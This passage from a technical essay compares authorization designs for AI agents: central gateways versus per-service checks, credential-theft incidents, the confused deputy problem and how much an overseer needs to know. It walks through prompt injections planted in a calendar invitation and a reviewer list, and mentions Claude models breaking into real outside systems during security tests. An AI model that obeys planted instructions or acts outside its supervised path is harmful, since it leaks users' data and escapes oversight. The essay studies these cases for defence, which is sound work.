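If nobody had changed the packet for a week, its zookie would be a week old and the nearest replica could answer the check. Checks with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones, so Zanzibar could answer most requests locally. The method depends on Google's Spanner database, which gives every change a timestamp. These timestamps preserve the order of related changes, even when the changes happen in different parts of the world.

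The guarantee is slightly weaker than immediate withdrawal, because Bob might still be able to open an older, unchanged document for a short time after his removal. The document service can prevent this by sending the zookie it received when it removed him, but the check is then slower.

Pang and colleagues published these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Permissions stored | More than 2 trillion, replicated in over 30 locations |
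| Requests | More than 10 million per second |
| Time for a check with an older zookie | About 3 ms at the median, 11 ms at the 95th percentile and 93 ms at the 99.9th |
| Availability | Above 99.999% for three years |

The times are the peaks from a week of live traffic. Google's engineers measured availability by replaying a sample of valid requests, and they excluded requests from applications that had exceeded their quotas. Even so, central checking doesn't have to be slow or out of date.

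Google could do this because it controlled both the engine and the applications. Hundreds of applications adopted one format for permissions, and their developers had them save a zookie with each new version of their content. The developers still defined what their applications' permissions meant. They wrote more than 1,500 configurations, with a median length of about 500 lines, and Google's engineers extended the shared model when applications such as Drive, Photos and Cloud needed something it couldn't express. Zanzibar therefore stored permissions and checked requests centrally, but the applications' developers kept much of the policy authority.

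A company that builds its own finance, document and workflow services could follow Google's example. Most companies buy such services from different vendors, which keep permissions in their own databases and have no reason to save another company's tokens with their documents. An overseer for those services would have to work from copies of their data or query each service as calls arrive. Even a company with its own Zanzibar would have to record every relevant ledger change there, such as the closing of a quarter, before the engine could account for it.

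## What can an attacker reach under each design?

A company that can't keep all its permissions in one engine the way Google does may instead put a gateway in front of its services and store a credential for each service there. An attacker who takes over the gateway can use all of those credentials to call the services without going through the decision point, which then can't refuse the calls. If each service keeps its own authority and there is no gateway, an attacker who breaks into the document service gets the documents but no credential for the ledger.

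The table compares what a single break-in exposes in the board-packet example.

| Attacker takes over | Gateway with stored credentials | Each service decides |
|---|---|---|
| The document service | Documents | Documents |
| The agent's computer | Whatever the gateway lets that agent do | Whatever the agent's tokens allow at each service |
| The gateway | All three services | There is no gateway |
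| The company's authorization server | Every user's access through the gateway | Every service that accepts its tokens |

If each request carries its own permissions, an attacker who takes over a helper agent gets only the narrowed token that the helper holds. But stealing finance's macaroon key would still give the attacker access to the whole ledger.

### One store of credentials

The best-documented theft from an intermediary involved Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers had given Drift OAuth tokens for their Salesforce accounts, which hold records about their own clients. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from these accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google's analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew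 of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker used genuine tokens, so the theft didn't depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The attacker also searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems, so the damage could spread beyond Salesforce. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

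The attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Even after the theft, those tokens worked only for accounts specifically connected to Drift, and Larsen and colleagues say that the attacker could not have reached any other account at the same companies.

Drift held a few kinds of token from many companies, so hundreds of companies each lost data from one or two services. A company's own gateway, like the board-packet gateway, holds many kinds of credential for one company, so a breach could expose data from all of that company's services at once. A breach at a vendor that hosts gateways for many companies could expose data from all the services of each one.

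LiteLLM is open-source software that many teams run to reach models from several AI companies through one interface, and it can also act as a gateway for MCP tools. On 21 October 2026, its official release system published a version containing malware. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the malware collected passwords and keys from the computers it ran on, including the keys for the AI companies' models in the gateway's database.

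The malicious version was available for about two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that it was downloaded about 49,000 times. The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within four and a half hours of the release. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. The download count is a poor guide to how many organisations were affected, since one company's automated systems can download the same package many times.

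*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the incident to another store of credentials, an internal platform on which LiteLLM ran agents. The company accidentally published a key to the platform in May and soon removed it, but never revoked it. The agents only needed to propose code changes, but the platform held a token with the organisation owner's access to every code repository. An attacker who got into this one experimental tool could therefore change how LiteLLM released its gateway, and could use other tokens stolen along the way to satisfy a rule requiring two engineers to approve each release.

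Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM in March. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that one research company found stolen material linked to 2,488 business domains, while another estimated the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations. These figures are larger than Drift's but are weaker evidence about gateways, because much of the material came from automated build systems. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also says the attack did not affect customers who ran the gateway's official container image.

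The October release did reach the container images, although LiteLLM says that customers on its private enterprise release were not affected. This makes it the better example of a compromised gateway, even though its extent is less certain. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, so some of the loss was unrelated to LiteLLM's role as a gateway. Any popular Python package could have spread it the same way.

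An attacker who compromises a computer running a gateway can reach the gateway's keys as well as whatever else is on the computer. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* describes AI proxies as high-value targets for this reason, and a gateway's logs can be a target too. Recovery also takes longer. LiteLLM told users who had installed the October version on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key the computer could reach. For a gateway in front of 40 services, that means replacing at least 40 credentials and checking 40 sets of records for misuse.

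### Separate services, separate mistakes

Without a gateway, there may be no single store of credentials to steal, but each service has its own authorization code, in which its developers can make mistakes. The project-management software company Asana introduced an MCP server in early May 2025. On 4 June, it found a bug that could expose one customer's data to MCP users at other companies. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana took the server offline to investigate, and the bug was not caused by an outside attack.

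Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the Asana bug affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk was limited to what an MCP user's permissions covered, and included task details, comments and uploaded files. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* says the leak lasted a month.

Asana's developers presumably understood their own projects and tasks better than any outside overseer could. That knowledge is the main argument for local authority, but it didn't prevent this mistake. A customer's gateway wouldn't have helped much either, because it can't control other companies' agents. The bug didn't, however, give anyone access to the customers' mail or ledgers. It may have affected more companies than the Drift theft did, but each risked losing data from only one service.

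Tests of public MCP servers suggest that serious mistakes are common. Padilla actively tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, about one for every six servers. They included ways to run unauthorised database queries and to read files outside the intended folder. Across all 640 servers that Padilla confirmed, 687 tools could run commands on the server without any access controls. Only 19 of the 68 reports had become fully public, so outsiders can't yet check most of them. The rate also doesn't measure the yearly chance of a break-in, because attackers may find a flaw within a day or never.

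Separate services can share these mistakes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies 24 confirmed MCP vulnerabilities in public records up to February 2026, most of them rated high or critical in severity. They occur in servers, clients and the development kits used to build both. A flaw in a development kit can affect every service built with it, so a company's finance, document and workflow services may all need the same urgent repair.

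Developers also repeat their mistakes across servers. Huang and colleagues found that a few developers had written a disproportionate share of the vulnerable servers in their sample. The three developers with the most servers also had the most vulnerable ones. About a third of their servers were vulnerable, compared with 46.4% of the whole sample, so these developers don't seem unusually careless. They have written more servers, so each of their bad habits appears in more places.

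A break-in can also spread from one service to another through the agent. Suppose an attacker takes over the workflow service and adds instructions to the list of reviewers. The agent reads the list and may follow the instructions in its next call to finance, using Alice's valid token. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) describes how planted instructions can affect calls to servers that no attacker has touched. It also quotes a 78.3% success rate for attacks on an agent connected to five MCP servers, from tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks. The figure comes secondhand from another company's blog, and without details of the tests it isn't a good estimate of the risk to an ordinary agent.

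A central overseer has an advantage here. It can keep a copy of each tool's description and raise an alert if the description changes. It can also check where the values in a call came from, as ToolFence does, which the finance service usually can't do.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can sometimes exploit a gateway's credentials without stealing them, by getting the gateway to use them on the attacker's behalf. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and when one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked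 only the compiler's permission.

A gateway is in a similar position because it acts for everyone who calls it, and its credential for the finance service may allow more than any one caller's own permissions do. Suppose Bob isn't allowed to see unpublished results, but his agent requests them and a badly written rule lets the request through. The finance service receives a valid request from the gateway and releases the figures. If the request doesn't identify Bob, the finance service can't correct the gateway's mistake. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, warns that under this arrangement an agent could export 50,000 customer records because the gateway's account has permission to do so.

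MCP forbids the gateway from fixing this by forwarding Bob's own token, which would let finance apply Bob's permissions. AuthZed's *MCP authorization patterns* explains that MCP bans forwarding because it hides who is making the request and lets a stolen token work across several services. If finance accepted forwarded tokens, and Alice's agent sent her token to an outside charting service with each call, anyone who ran or broke into that service could use the token to read the ledger as Alice. They could also use it on any other service that accepted it.

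The ban complements MCP's rule that a service must refuse tokens issued for another service. If the charting service forwards Alice's token despite the ban, the finance service will reject it, as long as it checks which service the token was issued for.

Trent compares four ways for a gateway to call a service on a user's behalf:

| The gateway's method | What finance learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
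| Uses its own credential | The gateway called | Finance can't apply Alice's limits |
| Forwards Alice's token | Alice's name, but not who is really calling | The token may work elsewhere if stolen, and MCP forbids forwarding |
| Adds a statement of who Alice is | Alice's name, on the gateway's word | Anyone can forge the statement if finance can't verify it |
| Exchanges Alice's token for a new one | Alice's name and, in one version, the agent's | The company has to run and protect the exchange |

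Trent recommends the exchange, in which the gateway sends Alice's token to an authorization server and receives a new token that works only at the finance service. In the better version, the new token names Alice as the user and the agent as the party acting for her. The finance service can then apply a rule like "Alice may read these results, but only through the board-packet agent", and its own records will show both names.

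This also reduces what an attacker gets from the gateway. If the gateway keeps no permanent credential for finance, an attacker inside it can misuse only the tokens of people who call during the break-in. Risk remains at the authorization server, which needs the strongest protection because it can issue a token for any user at any service that trusts it. The exchange also doesn't help when planted text steers Alice's own agent, because the new token would correctly name Alice and her agent even though Alice never wanted the request.

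A design without a central gateway can still have intermediaries. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 OAuth servers they tested (68%) also called outside services on behalf of their users. Each of these servers checks the tokens that agents send and uses its own tokens to reach an outside account, so it can become a confused deputy too. Under MCP, such a server should get the user's approval for the outside service separately and not reuse the agent's token. But a company without a central gateway may still have several smaller collections of its users' tokens, run by different vendors.

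### Calls outside the supervised path

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Once a tool call leaves the supervised path, only the receiving system's checks can stop it, and those checks failed in all four incidents.

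Even if every approved agent uses the gateway, the finance service should therefore at least refuse calls that come from anywhere else.

### One gateway or forty services?

Simple arithmetic shows what a company gives up under each design. All the inputs are invented, because nobody has reliable figures for the yearly chance of a break-in at a gateway or an MCP server.

Suppose one gateway holds the credentials for 40 services and has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. Under the per-service design, there is no gateway, and each service has an independent 2% chance of being compromised that year.

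```
One gateway
  average services exposed per year = 0.01 × 40 = 0.4
  chance that all 40 are exposed    = 1%

Forty separate services
  average services exposed per year = 0.02 × 40 = 0.8
  chance of at least one            = 1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%
  chance that all 40 are exposed    = 0.02^40 ≈ 10^−68
```

The gateway exposes half as many services on average, but a single break-in exposes all of them. Over a century, the company with the gateway would expect one year in which an attacker reaches every service and 99 years with no break-in. The company with separate services would expect about 55 years with a break-in, usually at one or two services. Its chance of losing five or more in any given year is about 0.1%.

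The number of services doesn't affect which average is lower, because both sides of the comparison are multiplied by 40. The gateway has the lower average whenever it is less likely to be compromised than a typical service. That seems plausible if a specialist team runs the gateway and small teams run the services. It is less certain if attackers try much harder to get into the gateway because of what it holds, and the two LiteLLM compromises in one year are a reason to doubt that 1% is always realistic.

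The average also counts losing 40 services together as exactly 40 times as bad as losing one. It could be much worse, because an attacker with access to the ledger, mail and workflow services can read an invoice, change the bank details and approve the payment. With these inputs, the gateway becomes the worse choice on average if losing all 40 services at once is more than 80 times as bad as losing one.

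Other changes to the assumptions affect the two designs differently:

| Assumption | Gateway: average exposed | Gateway: chance of losing all 40 | Separate: average exposed | Separate: chance of losing all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.4 | 1% | 0.8 | Almost zero |
| Half of each separate service's risk comes from a library they all share | 0.4 | 1% | 0.8 | 1% |
| Attackers can also reach the services behind the gateway directly, at 2% each | 1.2 | 1% | 0.8 | Almost zero |
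| The gateway stores no credentials, and a break-in exposes only the four services in use | 0.04 | Almost zero | 0.8 | Almost zero |

If the services share a library, the average stays the same, but one flaw can expose all 40, which removes the main benefit of keeping them separate. The findings about development kits and repeated mistakes suggest that some overlap of this kind is likely, but nobody has measured how much.

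If attackers can bypass the gateway, the central design has the higher average instead of the lower one, because the services keep all their own flaws and the gateway adds another way in. A company gets the lower figure of 0.4 only if its services refuse every call that doesn't come from the gateway, and many vendors' services may not support that restriction.

Where the credentials are stored matters more than anything else in the table. A gateway that exchanges tokens for each call can have a lower average loss than separate services and almost no chance of losing everything, as long as the authorization server behind it stays secure. Without a gateway, if the agent's computer holds long-lived tokens for all 40 services, an attacker who takes it over can use every token up to its limits.

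The services are also unlikely to be equally valuable. Suppose a break-in at finance would do as much damage as 100 break-ins at an ordinary service. The gateway would still have the lower expected yearly loss, at 1.39 units (1% of 139) compared with 2.78 for separate services. But the finance department may protect its ledger much better than other departments protect their services. If finance's chance of a break-in is 0.2%, the expected loss for separate services falls to 0.98, below the gateway's 1.39. Keeping finance's credentials out of the gateway and putting the other 39 services behind it would reduce the loss further, to 0.59.

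## How much does the overseer need to know?

Keeping finance's credentials out of the gateway limits what an attacker can do after breaking into it. But the gateway may still hold a copy of finance's rules, the facts those rules depend on and a log of the figures that passed through. An attacker or a curious member of the overseer's staff could learn a lot from these without calling the ledger.

Under the principle of least knowledge, each component gets only the information its task needs. This limit also covers information about other components' rules. Governments apply a similar need-to-know rule to classified files. An official cleared for secret material may read a particular secret file only if the job requires it.

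In software design, the best-known version is the Law of Demeter, which Karl Lieberherr and Ian Holland developed at Northeastern University in the late 1980s and named after their research project. Under this rule, code inside an object may call on the object itself, its direct parts, the arguments it receives and any objects it creates. It should not reach through one object to get at another. For example, a gateway could find out whether a quarter has closed in either of these ways:

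```
finance.ledger().period("2026-Q3").entries().last().type() == "closing"

finance.isClosed("2026-Q3")
```

The first line works only if the programmer who writes it knows how finance arranges the ledger, and it breaks when that arrangement changes. The second relies on one function that finance has agreed to provide, but finance's developers have to write and maintain such a function for every piece of information other systems need. Lieberherr and Holland mainly wanted to make programs easier to change, but writing code the second way also limits what information one component can get from another.

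Least knowledge overlaps with least privilege, since permission to read a file is a privilege. But an overseer gets much of its information in other ways, such as copies of rules, forwarded requests and logs. A monitoring server that can't change, send or stop anything could still hold every service's rules and data. An emergency switch that can halt every agent in the company needs little more than a list of the agents.

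### Three levels of knowledge

The overseer of the board-packet agent could have full access, reading the content of every call and response as well as all three services' rules.

It could instead receive only decision records, which show who requested what and whether the service allowed it. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose a minimum content for such records:

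- the agent, and the user or system it acts for
- the tool or resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time, and an identifier that links related requests
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

None of these fields has to contain the quarter's figures. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes OAuth, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, but it is not yet a standard.

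An overseer that knows even less could only ask a service whether it would allow an action, and get a yes or no. It could check the agent's plan this way before work begins, by asking the finance service about the third-quarter results, the document service about the draft and the workflow service about the notice. An early "no" would keep the agent from getting stuck halfway through the job, although the answer could change before the agent makes the call.

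The table shows what a competent overseer could detect at each level.

| Event | Full access | Decision records | Yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests payroll and finance refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent reads the 2019 results, which finance allows but Alice didn't need | Yes | Only if the record names the period | No |
| The agent makes 500 reads in an hour | Yes | Yes | No |
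| The draft quotes notes on a pending lawsuit | Yes | No | No |
| A mistake in finance's rules lets every employee read unpublished results | Yes, if its staff understand the rules | Perhaps, from unexpected names in the records | Yes, if it asks about someone finance should refuse |

Yes-or-no answers are better for checking rules than for watching agents. The overseer's staff could ask every night whether a canteen employee may read unpublished results. If finance's rules wrongly allowed it, the staff would find out without seeing the rules.

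Even individual answers disclose information. Suppose finance lets agents make payments up to a whole-dollar limit between $1 and $1,024. The overseer can find the exact limit with ten yes-or-no questions, because each answer can halve the remaining range. If the answer for Example Corp's results changes from yes to no, the overseer's staff may guess that a deal is under way. Finance can make these inferences harder by limiting the number of questions and recording who asks them.

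### Why a full log is a target

A full log of the work on the board packet would contain the unpublished figures, every draft and the reviewers' names. Even if finance restricts those figures to twelve people, anyone who can read the log can see them. If finance withdraws Alice's access on Tuesday, the copy made on Monday is still in the log. An attacker with a copy of the rules could also work out which calls will succeed before making any.

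Surapani and colleagues call a complete log a high-value target because it may include the user's whole task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of the access tokens. They suggest protections such as encrypting selected fields, restricting what people may use the log for and controlling how long the company keeps it.

A company can't always solve the problem by keeping no log. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically so that people can trace them, and some agents may fall into that category. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, the act specifies the outcome but not the system design, so it doesn't require companies to put every service's data in one place.

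Reading more text also gives attackers more ways to influence an overseer that uses a language model. For this reason, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode doesn't receive tool outputs. Adding a few facts about its surroundings still improved the classifier, so such facts may help an overseer more than the full text of every response.

### The calendar invitation, step by step

The main objection to least knowledge is that some harms appear only across services. The calendar assistant from the first section is a good example. Surapani and colleagues follow the case from the user's request to the final record:

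1. The user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. The system gives the agent permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The agent lists the meetings, which the enforcement point allows.
3. The invitations come back, including one that asks for the user's salary information to go to an outside address. The system labels their text as untrusted.
4. The agent proposes to look up the salary and to email the outside address. The enforcement point refuses both calls, because they go beyond the agent's permission and came from untrusted text.
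5. The enforcement point writes a record of the rule it applied, the sources that influenced the call and the outcome, with sensitive arguments removed.
6. The user reviews the refusal and can confirm it, approve the action once or set a narrower permission.

Now suppose only the services check the calls. The user is allowed to see her own salary, so the personnel service permits the lookup. She is also allowed to write to people outside the company, so the mail service sends the message. Both services apply their own rules correctly, but the attacker still learns her salary.

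A single check in front of the email would have a different view of it depending on its position:

| Position | What the check sees | What it can do about the email |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Block it, but without knowing that the arguments came from the invitation unless another component supplies that fact. A helper agent that calls the mail tool directly avoids the check |
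| Wrapped around the mail tool | The recipient's address | Enforce a rule against outside recipients, but not tell this message from one the user wanted |
| At the mail service | A valid token and an outside recipient | Refuse all outside mail or allow this message, unless the request carries more of its history |
| At the orchestrating agent, which plans the work and assigns it to helpers | The user's request, the invitation and the source of each argument | Refuse for the right reasons, but only if the call passes through it |

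Surapani and colleagues conclude that no single position provides both a view of the workflow and control of the boundary. They recommend several layers of checks, including one at the service, the only place that can stop a call that bypasses the orchestrating agent.

This is a good argument for giving somebody a view across services, but a weaker one for giving the overseer full access. The refusals in step 4 depended on the limits of the task and on a label for each source. The enforcement point didn't need the salary or the contents of the invitation. The program around the agent could send the mail service a single signed label indicating whether the recipient's address came from the user. The mail service could hold any outside message that arrived without such a label, and it would receive no other information about the task.

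The labels are hard to keep accurate. If the agent summarises twenty invitations in one paragraph and then writes an email from the summary, software may not be able to tell which invitation influenced which sentence. Surapani and colleagues list tracking such influence through summaries and an agent's memory as an open research problem.

An overseer that sees only decision records could still notice a calendar read, a salary lookup and an email to an outside address within a few seconds of each other, and raise an alarm without reading any of the content. But the mail service would already have sent the message, unless it held outside mail until the overseer had checked the records.

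### When every read is allowed

Sometimes no single call is suspicious. Suppose the board-packet agent is allowed to read from three services. The ledger lists one subsidiary's costs separately for the first time, the document service has a new folder named after a law firm that handles company sales, and the workflow service lists weekly meetings between the finance director and a competitor. Each service is right to allow the read because each fact is harmless alone, but together they suggest that the company is about to sell the subsidiary. The agent may then say so in a draft that goes to people who aren't supposed to know.

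Surapani and colleagues call this aggregation and compare it to an older database problem. Suppose a personnel database gives out salary totals but not individual salaries. The total for the twelve people in a department is $1,500,000, and the total for the eleven who aren't its director is $1,290,000. Anyone who asks for both totals can work out that the director earns $210,000. A database can check for some of these combinations because it receives all the questions and holds all the data. An agent combines text from separate services, and no service has a record of what the agent got from the others. Limits on cumulative spending are easier to enforce because a shared record can add up dollars, while there is no obvious way to calculate how much separate pieces of text reveal together.

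Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements. Limits on aggregation were the only requirement for which no family rated higher than "partial". Tracking the flow of information and recording where data came from both got "partial". The other eight families and all three complete system designs they examined got "none". No mechanism they reviewed limits an agent's cumulative use of information to what its original task needs. Two of the authors assigned the ratings. The result covers only the literature they reviewed, so it doesn't prove that such a mechanism is impossible.

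Full access wouldn't solve this either. The overseer would have all three facts, but somebody would still have to tell it that the combination is sensitive. A rule against combining these facts would also reveal the planned sale to whoever maintains the overseer's rules.

The overseer could enforce a cruder limit using only categories. Finance could label the subsidiary's accounts "restricted group A", and the other services could give the folder and the meetings the same label. The overseer could then stop any task that reads from that group in more than one service, without knowing what the group has in common. This would block some legitimate work and miss combinations that nobody foresaw.

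Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes looking for dangerous combinations before any agent runs. The method arranges the company's resources in a tree and measures how far apart two actions are:

```
distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

D is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0 and its departments at depth 1. F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions in different departments are therefore between 0.5 and 1 apart, while two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart. If two agents can communicate, the method takes the largest distance between any action available to one and any action available to the other. With a threshold of 0.4, it would flag a helper that reads the ledger and can talk to a helper that sends notices from another department.

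This analysis requires a list of permissions and some sensitivity labels, but none of the data. It measures what agents could do together rather than what they have done. It would flag the board-packet team, because the team's job is to carry information between departments. Parisel presents it as a way to choose which arrangements need approvals or checks while the agents are running. The method compares pairs of agents, so a company would have to separately review any single agent that holds both permissions.

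### Ways to share less

An overseer can often connect events from several services without seeing their content. It can do this with opaque handles, which are random strings that stand for information stored in another system. If finance's authorization server issues access tokens as opaque handles, they contain no names or permissions, and anyone who wants those details has to ask the server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend such tokens when the usual kind would disclose too much. A thief could still use a stolen token, so they also advise services to log an identifier or a hash (a short code computed from the token) instead of the token itself. The overseer could then see that one permission covered ten calls and ask finance to cancel it, but couldn't use the permission or read its terms.

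Tools can use handles for their own data too. The document service could refer to the draft packet as "doc-c41e" so that the overseer's records don't show its title. Under guidance from Model Context Protocol (2026), such a handle gives its holder no rights, so the service should check on every call whether the caller may use it. If a server has no login, the handle works like a password, so the server should make it hard to guess and let it expire.

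Decision records can also be short but verifiable. Finance could keep its full record of the query and send the overseer this:

```
{
  "time":     "2026-11-12T14:20:07Z",
  "agent":    "board-packet-agent",
  "user":     "u-58c1",
  "service":  "finance",
  "action":   "query_financials",
  "decision": "allow",
  "task":     "t-2291",
  "fullRecordHash": "9f3c...",
  "previousHash":   "41ab..."
}
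```

The first hash commits finance to its full record. If an investigator later asks for the record, the overseer can recompute its hash and confirm that nobody has changed the record. The second hash links this entry to the one before it, so nobody can remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain. Finance has to add a random value to the full record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the likely contents, hash each guess and look for a match.

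The task number needs some care, because two services that receive the same number can match their logs. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that all of the agent's tokens refer to a record of the task the user approved. Without that record, McGuinness argues, the tokens have "no shared, auditable boundary". A related proposal by McGuinness allows each service to receive a different identifier for the same task. The system that issued the identifiers can connect them, but the finance service and an outside charting company can't match their records by task number.

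Services can also notify the overseer of changes without giving it a copy of their permissions. They can do this with the Shared Signals Framework, which delivers signed messages about events such as the end of a user's session. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework in September 2025, along with two sets of standard events. Tulshibagwale (2025) explains in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications* that the sender and receiver agree beforehand on the types of event and the people they concern. The overseer could therefore receive events only about employees who use agents.

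In the earlier merger example, a signal at 10:02 would have let the overseer refuse the call from Alice's agent at 10:06. The overseer would only have to know that Alice's access had changed, not that there was a merger. Kasselman and colleagues would require the receiver to stop using any stored decision the event invalidates. The receiver could discard its tokens, end the session or ask for a new decision.

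A signal can arrive late or get lost, so finance still needs its own check when it releases the figures. The standard events mostly concern accounts and sessions, so finance would have to define its own event for something like the closing of a quarter. Products from different vendors may not yet work together smoothly. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the group responsible for a common profile decided in September 2026 to revise it and restart the review.

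### What MCP standardises for tracing

Linked records depend on each call carrying something that links it to the others. MCP has no sessions, and a server may not assume that two calls belong to the same task because they arrived over the same connection. For the trace identifier mentioned earlier, the July 2026 revision reserves field names and fixes the format. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) gives this example:

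```
"traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
```

The long part identifies the whole trace, and the shorter part after it identifies the step that made the call. The program running the board-packet agent would have to use the same trace number for all three services. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) adds that the trace can continue into any systems the MCP server calls.

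MCP leaves most of an auditor's other questions open:

| Question | What MCP provides |
|---|---|
| Which calls belong together? | An optional trace number in a fixed format |
| Which program made the call? | A name that the program reports about itself, which servers shouldn't rely on for security |
| Who has to keep a log? | A recommendation that clients log tool use for audits |
| What did the service decide, and under which rule? | No standard record |

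The trace number also works against least knowledge, because every service receives the same one. Another reserved field, called baggage, can carry labels the client chooses. A client that put the task's title there would send it to all three services.

MCP still has a logging feature, but it carries diagnostic messages from servers to clients and isn't an audit log. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) now advises developers against adopting it and recommends ordinary program logs or OpenTelemetry, a common set of monitoring tools. Duraphe, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, argues that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This is fair for logging but too strong for tracing, given MCP's reserved trace fields.

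Companies can fill the gap themselves by requiring trace numbers and a common record format from every service they use. Few seem to have managed it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

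## What does the record of federated access control show?

Organisations had to share control over access long before AI agents existed. In federated access control, one organisation vouches for a user and another decides what that user may do with its resources. For example, if a member of the audit committee works for an outside firm, the firm could confirm her identity while the company decides which packets she may open.

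Most of what we know about federated access control comes from the experience of people who built or ran the systems. Nobody compared two designs on the same work.

### Binding permissions to keys

In the 1990s, a digital certificate usually tied a cryptographic key to a person's name. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) argued in *Decentralized Trust Management* that a service has to determine whether to trust a key for a particular purpose, and that the holder's name isn't enough to decide this. After checking the certificate, the service still had to look up what the named person was allowed to do and decide whether that covered the request. Certificates didn't help with these steps, so developers wrote the code for them again in every application.

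The PolicyMaker system attaches permissions directly to keys, so its decisions don't depend on the signer's name or rank. A company could let one key sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone and up to $5,000 with a second authorized signature. The application passes the request, the credentials and its own policy to a shared engine, which can return yes, no, or the conditions that would make the request acceptable.

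Authority stays with the service, which chooses whose credentials to accept. It may accept one issuer for small transactions but require a more reliable one for large ones. Blaze and colleagues rejected a single worldwide hierarchy of certifiers because it would force competitors to trust each other. The engine passes the requested action, uninterpreted, to rules that the service or its credentials supply. In the board-packet example, finance would still define "Q3 2026".

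A PolicyMaker credential can add permissions but not remove them, so it cannot express "everyone on the committee except Bob". Blaze and colleagues supported their argument with examples and a prototype, which show that the design is possible but not that it reduces mistakes. Later designs such as macaroons also put permissions in the credential, but scientific computing relied on identities for about two decades.

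### Three ways to run a shared grid

A computing grid connects machines at many institutions so that researchers can use them together. The people and institutions that share a grid for one purpose, such as an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), are called a virtual organisation.

At first, each grid site kept a file that matched every outside user to a local account. Chadwick (2005), in *Authorisation in Grid computing*, points out that this gave the site's administrators as much work as possible, because they had to list every user and restrict each account individually. A grid with C users and P sites could need C × P arrangements between them. If users and sites deal with a trusted intermediary instead, the grid needs only C + P. For 10,000 users and 1,000 sites, that is 11,000 arrangements instead of 10 million.

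The Community Authorization Service (CAS) was an early intermediary of this kind. *A Community Authorization Service for Group Collaboration*, by Pearlman, Welch and colleagues, describes how a site grants a community access to a block of resources, and the community's server gives each member a signed permission for part of it. The member can do only what both the site and the community allow. If a site lets a climate project read and write one folder, and the project lets Alice read one dataset in it, she can read that dataset and nothing else.

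This limits the harm from a break-in at the community's server. An attacker could give outsiders access to everything a site had granted to the project, but not to the site's other files. Pearlman and colleagues tested a prototype with climate data and found that it worked, but published no measurements. They also left open how to limit total use, because the server would need usage reports from every site.

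European researchers built the Virtual Organization Membership Service (VOMS) for the same problem. Alfieri, Cecchini and colleagues explain in *Managing Dynamic User Communities in a Grid of Autonomous Resources* that a VOMS server signs a statement of the user's groups and roles, which the user presents with their identity. The site then decides what those roles allow and can ban individual users.

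PERMIS gives the site's policy more control. Managers at any organisation can issue signed certificates that assign roles to their staff, but the resource owner's policy specifies which managers are trusted and which roles each may assign. The policy can also reject certificates over a certain age, even if the issuer made them valid for longer.

| | CAS | VOMS | PERMIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outside organisation supplies | Permissions for each member | Each member's groups and roles | Each member's roles |
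| Who decides on a request | The community, within the site's limits | The site | The site, through a policy its owner writes |
| Can the site ban one person? | Not easily, because requests come in the community's name | Yes | Yes |

Pearlman and colleagues, who built CAS, maintained that sites kept ultimate control under it. Alfieri and colleagues, who built VOMS, objected that CAS took the final decision away from the site's administrator. Both had a point, because a site could shrink or cancel the community's whole allocation but couldn't easily treat one member differently from another. A finance department that accepted every request made in the name of "the company's agents" would have the same problem if a single agent misbehaved.

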